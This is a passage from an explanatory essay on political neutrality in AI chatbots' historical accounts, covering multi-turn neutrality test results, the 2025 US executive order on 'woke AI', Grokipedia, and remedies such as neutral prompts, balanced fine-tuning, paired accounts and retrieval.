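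The ranking changed again when Vetto, a company that sells AI evaluations, tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57 percent, GPT-5.5 34 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 percent. Gemini had looked the most neutral in 30 words but came last when the user kept pressing it. Presenting both sides once and staying neutral under pressure seem to be separate skills.

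None of these tests covers accounts of past events. Anthropic's includes "narratives", but the model makes these stories up. The Post asked whether the country should keep *Citizens United*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision on election spending, not how the decision came about. But if a 30-word limit can double the share of one-sided answers, a one-paragraph account of Seattle may be more slanted than a full page by the same model.

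### The US government's order

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not rank accuracy, neutrality and disclosure.

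The order's historical example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of figures such as the Founding Fathers, a factual error that can be checked against portraits. The two accounts of Seattle composed earlier would both meet a requirement for historical accuracy, so the order's wording on history does little to address framing.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and collect documents about each model from its vendor. These documents can show a developer's instructions and tests, but they are less likely to show a slant the developer has not looked for.

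Hall, writing shortly before or around the time of that guidance, thought the administration was responding to a real anxiety but had not said how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Schaul reports that some Democrats feared the order would push models to the right. The LessWrong post expresses concern that exaggerated claims of left-wing bias could help a president coerce companies into favouring him. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, says neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and worries more about harm to vulnerable groups.

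Most of the outside tests found the lean that conservatives complain about. But a government that buys models has an interest in how they describe its record, so it would be a poor sole judge of their neutrality. Companies have incentives too. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

### Replacing the encyclopedia

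Elon Musk's company xAI tried to correct a slant by building a new reference work, Grokipedia. Studies by Mohammadi and Yasseri and by Posztos found that some of its articles were to the right of Wikipedia's and that others exaggerated their subjects' politics.

Neither result meets the standard of equal approval, although neither study asked readers whether their views were fairly included. A correction in one direction helps only if the original was slanted in the other, and it adds a slant to an account that was already fair. Grokipedia could still be useful as a second account alongside Wikipedia's, which is what Fisher and colleagues mean by neutrality through a diversity of systems. But if Grokipedia's article is largely a copy, its agreement with Wikipedia's is not independent confirmation.

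### Changing the prompt, the text or the reading

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be neutral. Westwood and colleagues found that people saw less left-leaning slant in answers when models were given a short instruction to be neutral. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the effect was strongest among Republicans and that users were more satisfied. Models given the instruction also expressed more ambivalence, which is appropriate for the death penalty but would make an account of the cause of secession worse. A user asking about history might do better with a narrower request, such as "Say which points historians dispute, and include the strongest evidence against your main explanation."

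Developers can also change the model. Fine-tuning on a balanced set of survey answers largely reversed the partisan leanings that Liu and colleagues had created. A balanced set of historical accounts would be harder to build, because its writers would first have to agree on what balance meant for each event.

Another option is to show readers two accounts side by side. A reader of both accounts of the Seattle strike would learn the facts that only one omits, but not those that both omit, such as the national union officers' threats.

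The effect of reading both accounts on opinion is harder to predict. In the Yale experiment, the liberal version moved readers 0.21 points to the left of Wikipedia's readers, and the conservative version moved them 0.11 points to the right. If those effects added up, someone who read both would end up 0.10 points to the left, the same position as readers of the default account. They may not add up, because each account could make readers more critical of the other. A pair of accounts is also balanced only if both are equally well written, and models often write the right-leaning one less forcefully.

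Citations are more useful for checking what an account includes than for finding what it omits. A text can cite many real sources that nearly all take one side, as the Romanian Wikipedia article on the Battle of Posada does. A list of sources would be more informative if it also showed who wrote each one, such as a union newspaper, a mayor writing a memoir or a later historian.

Retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up documents before answering, can supply facts that training left out, but it can also pass on the slant of those documents. A developer could have the chatbot search in several languages, or draw on sources with different politics, and compare the facts in each before writing. In the case of the Seattle general strike, a chatbot that retrieved both the Union Record and Hanson's own account would still need a third source, such as Gold's history, to include the national union officers'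 threats.
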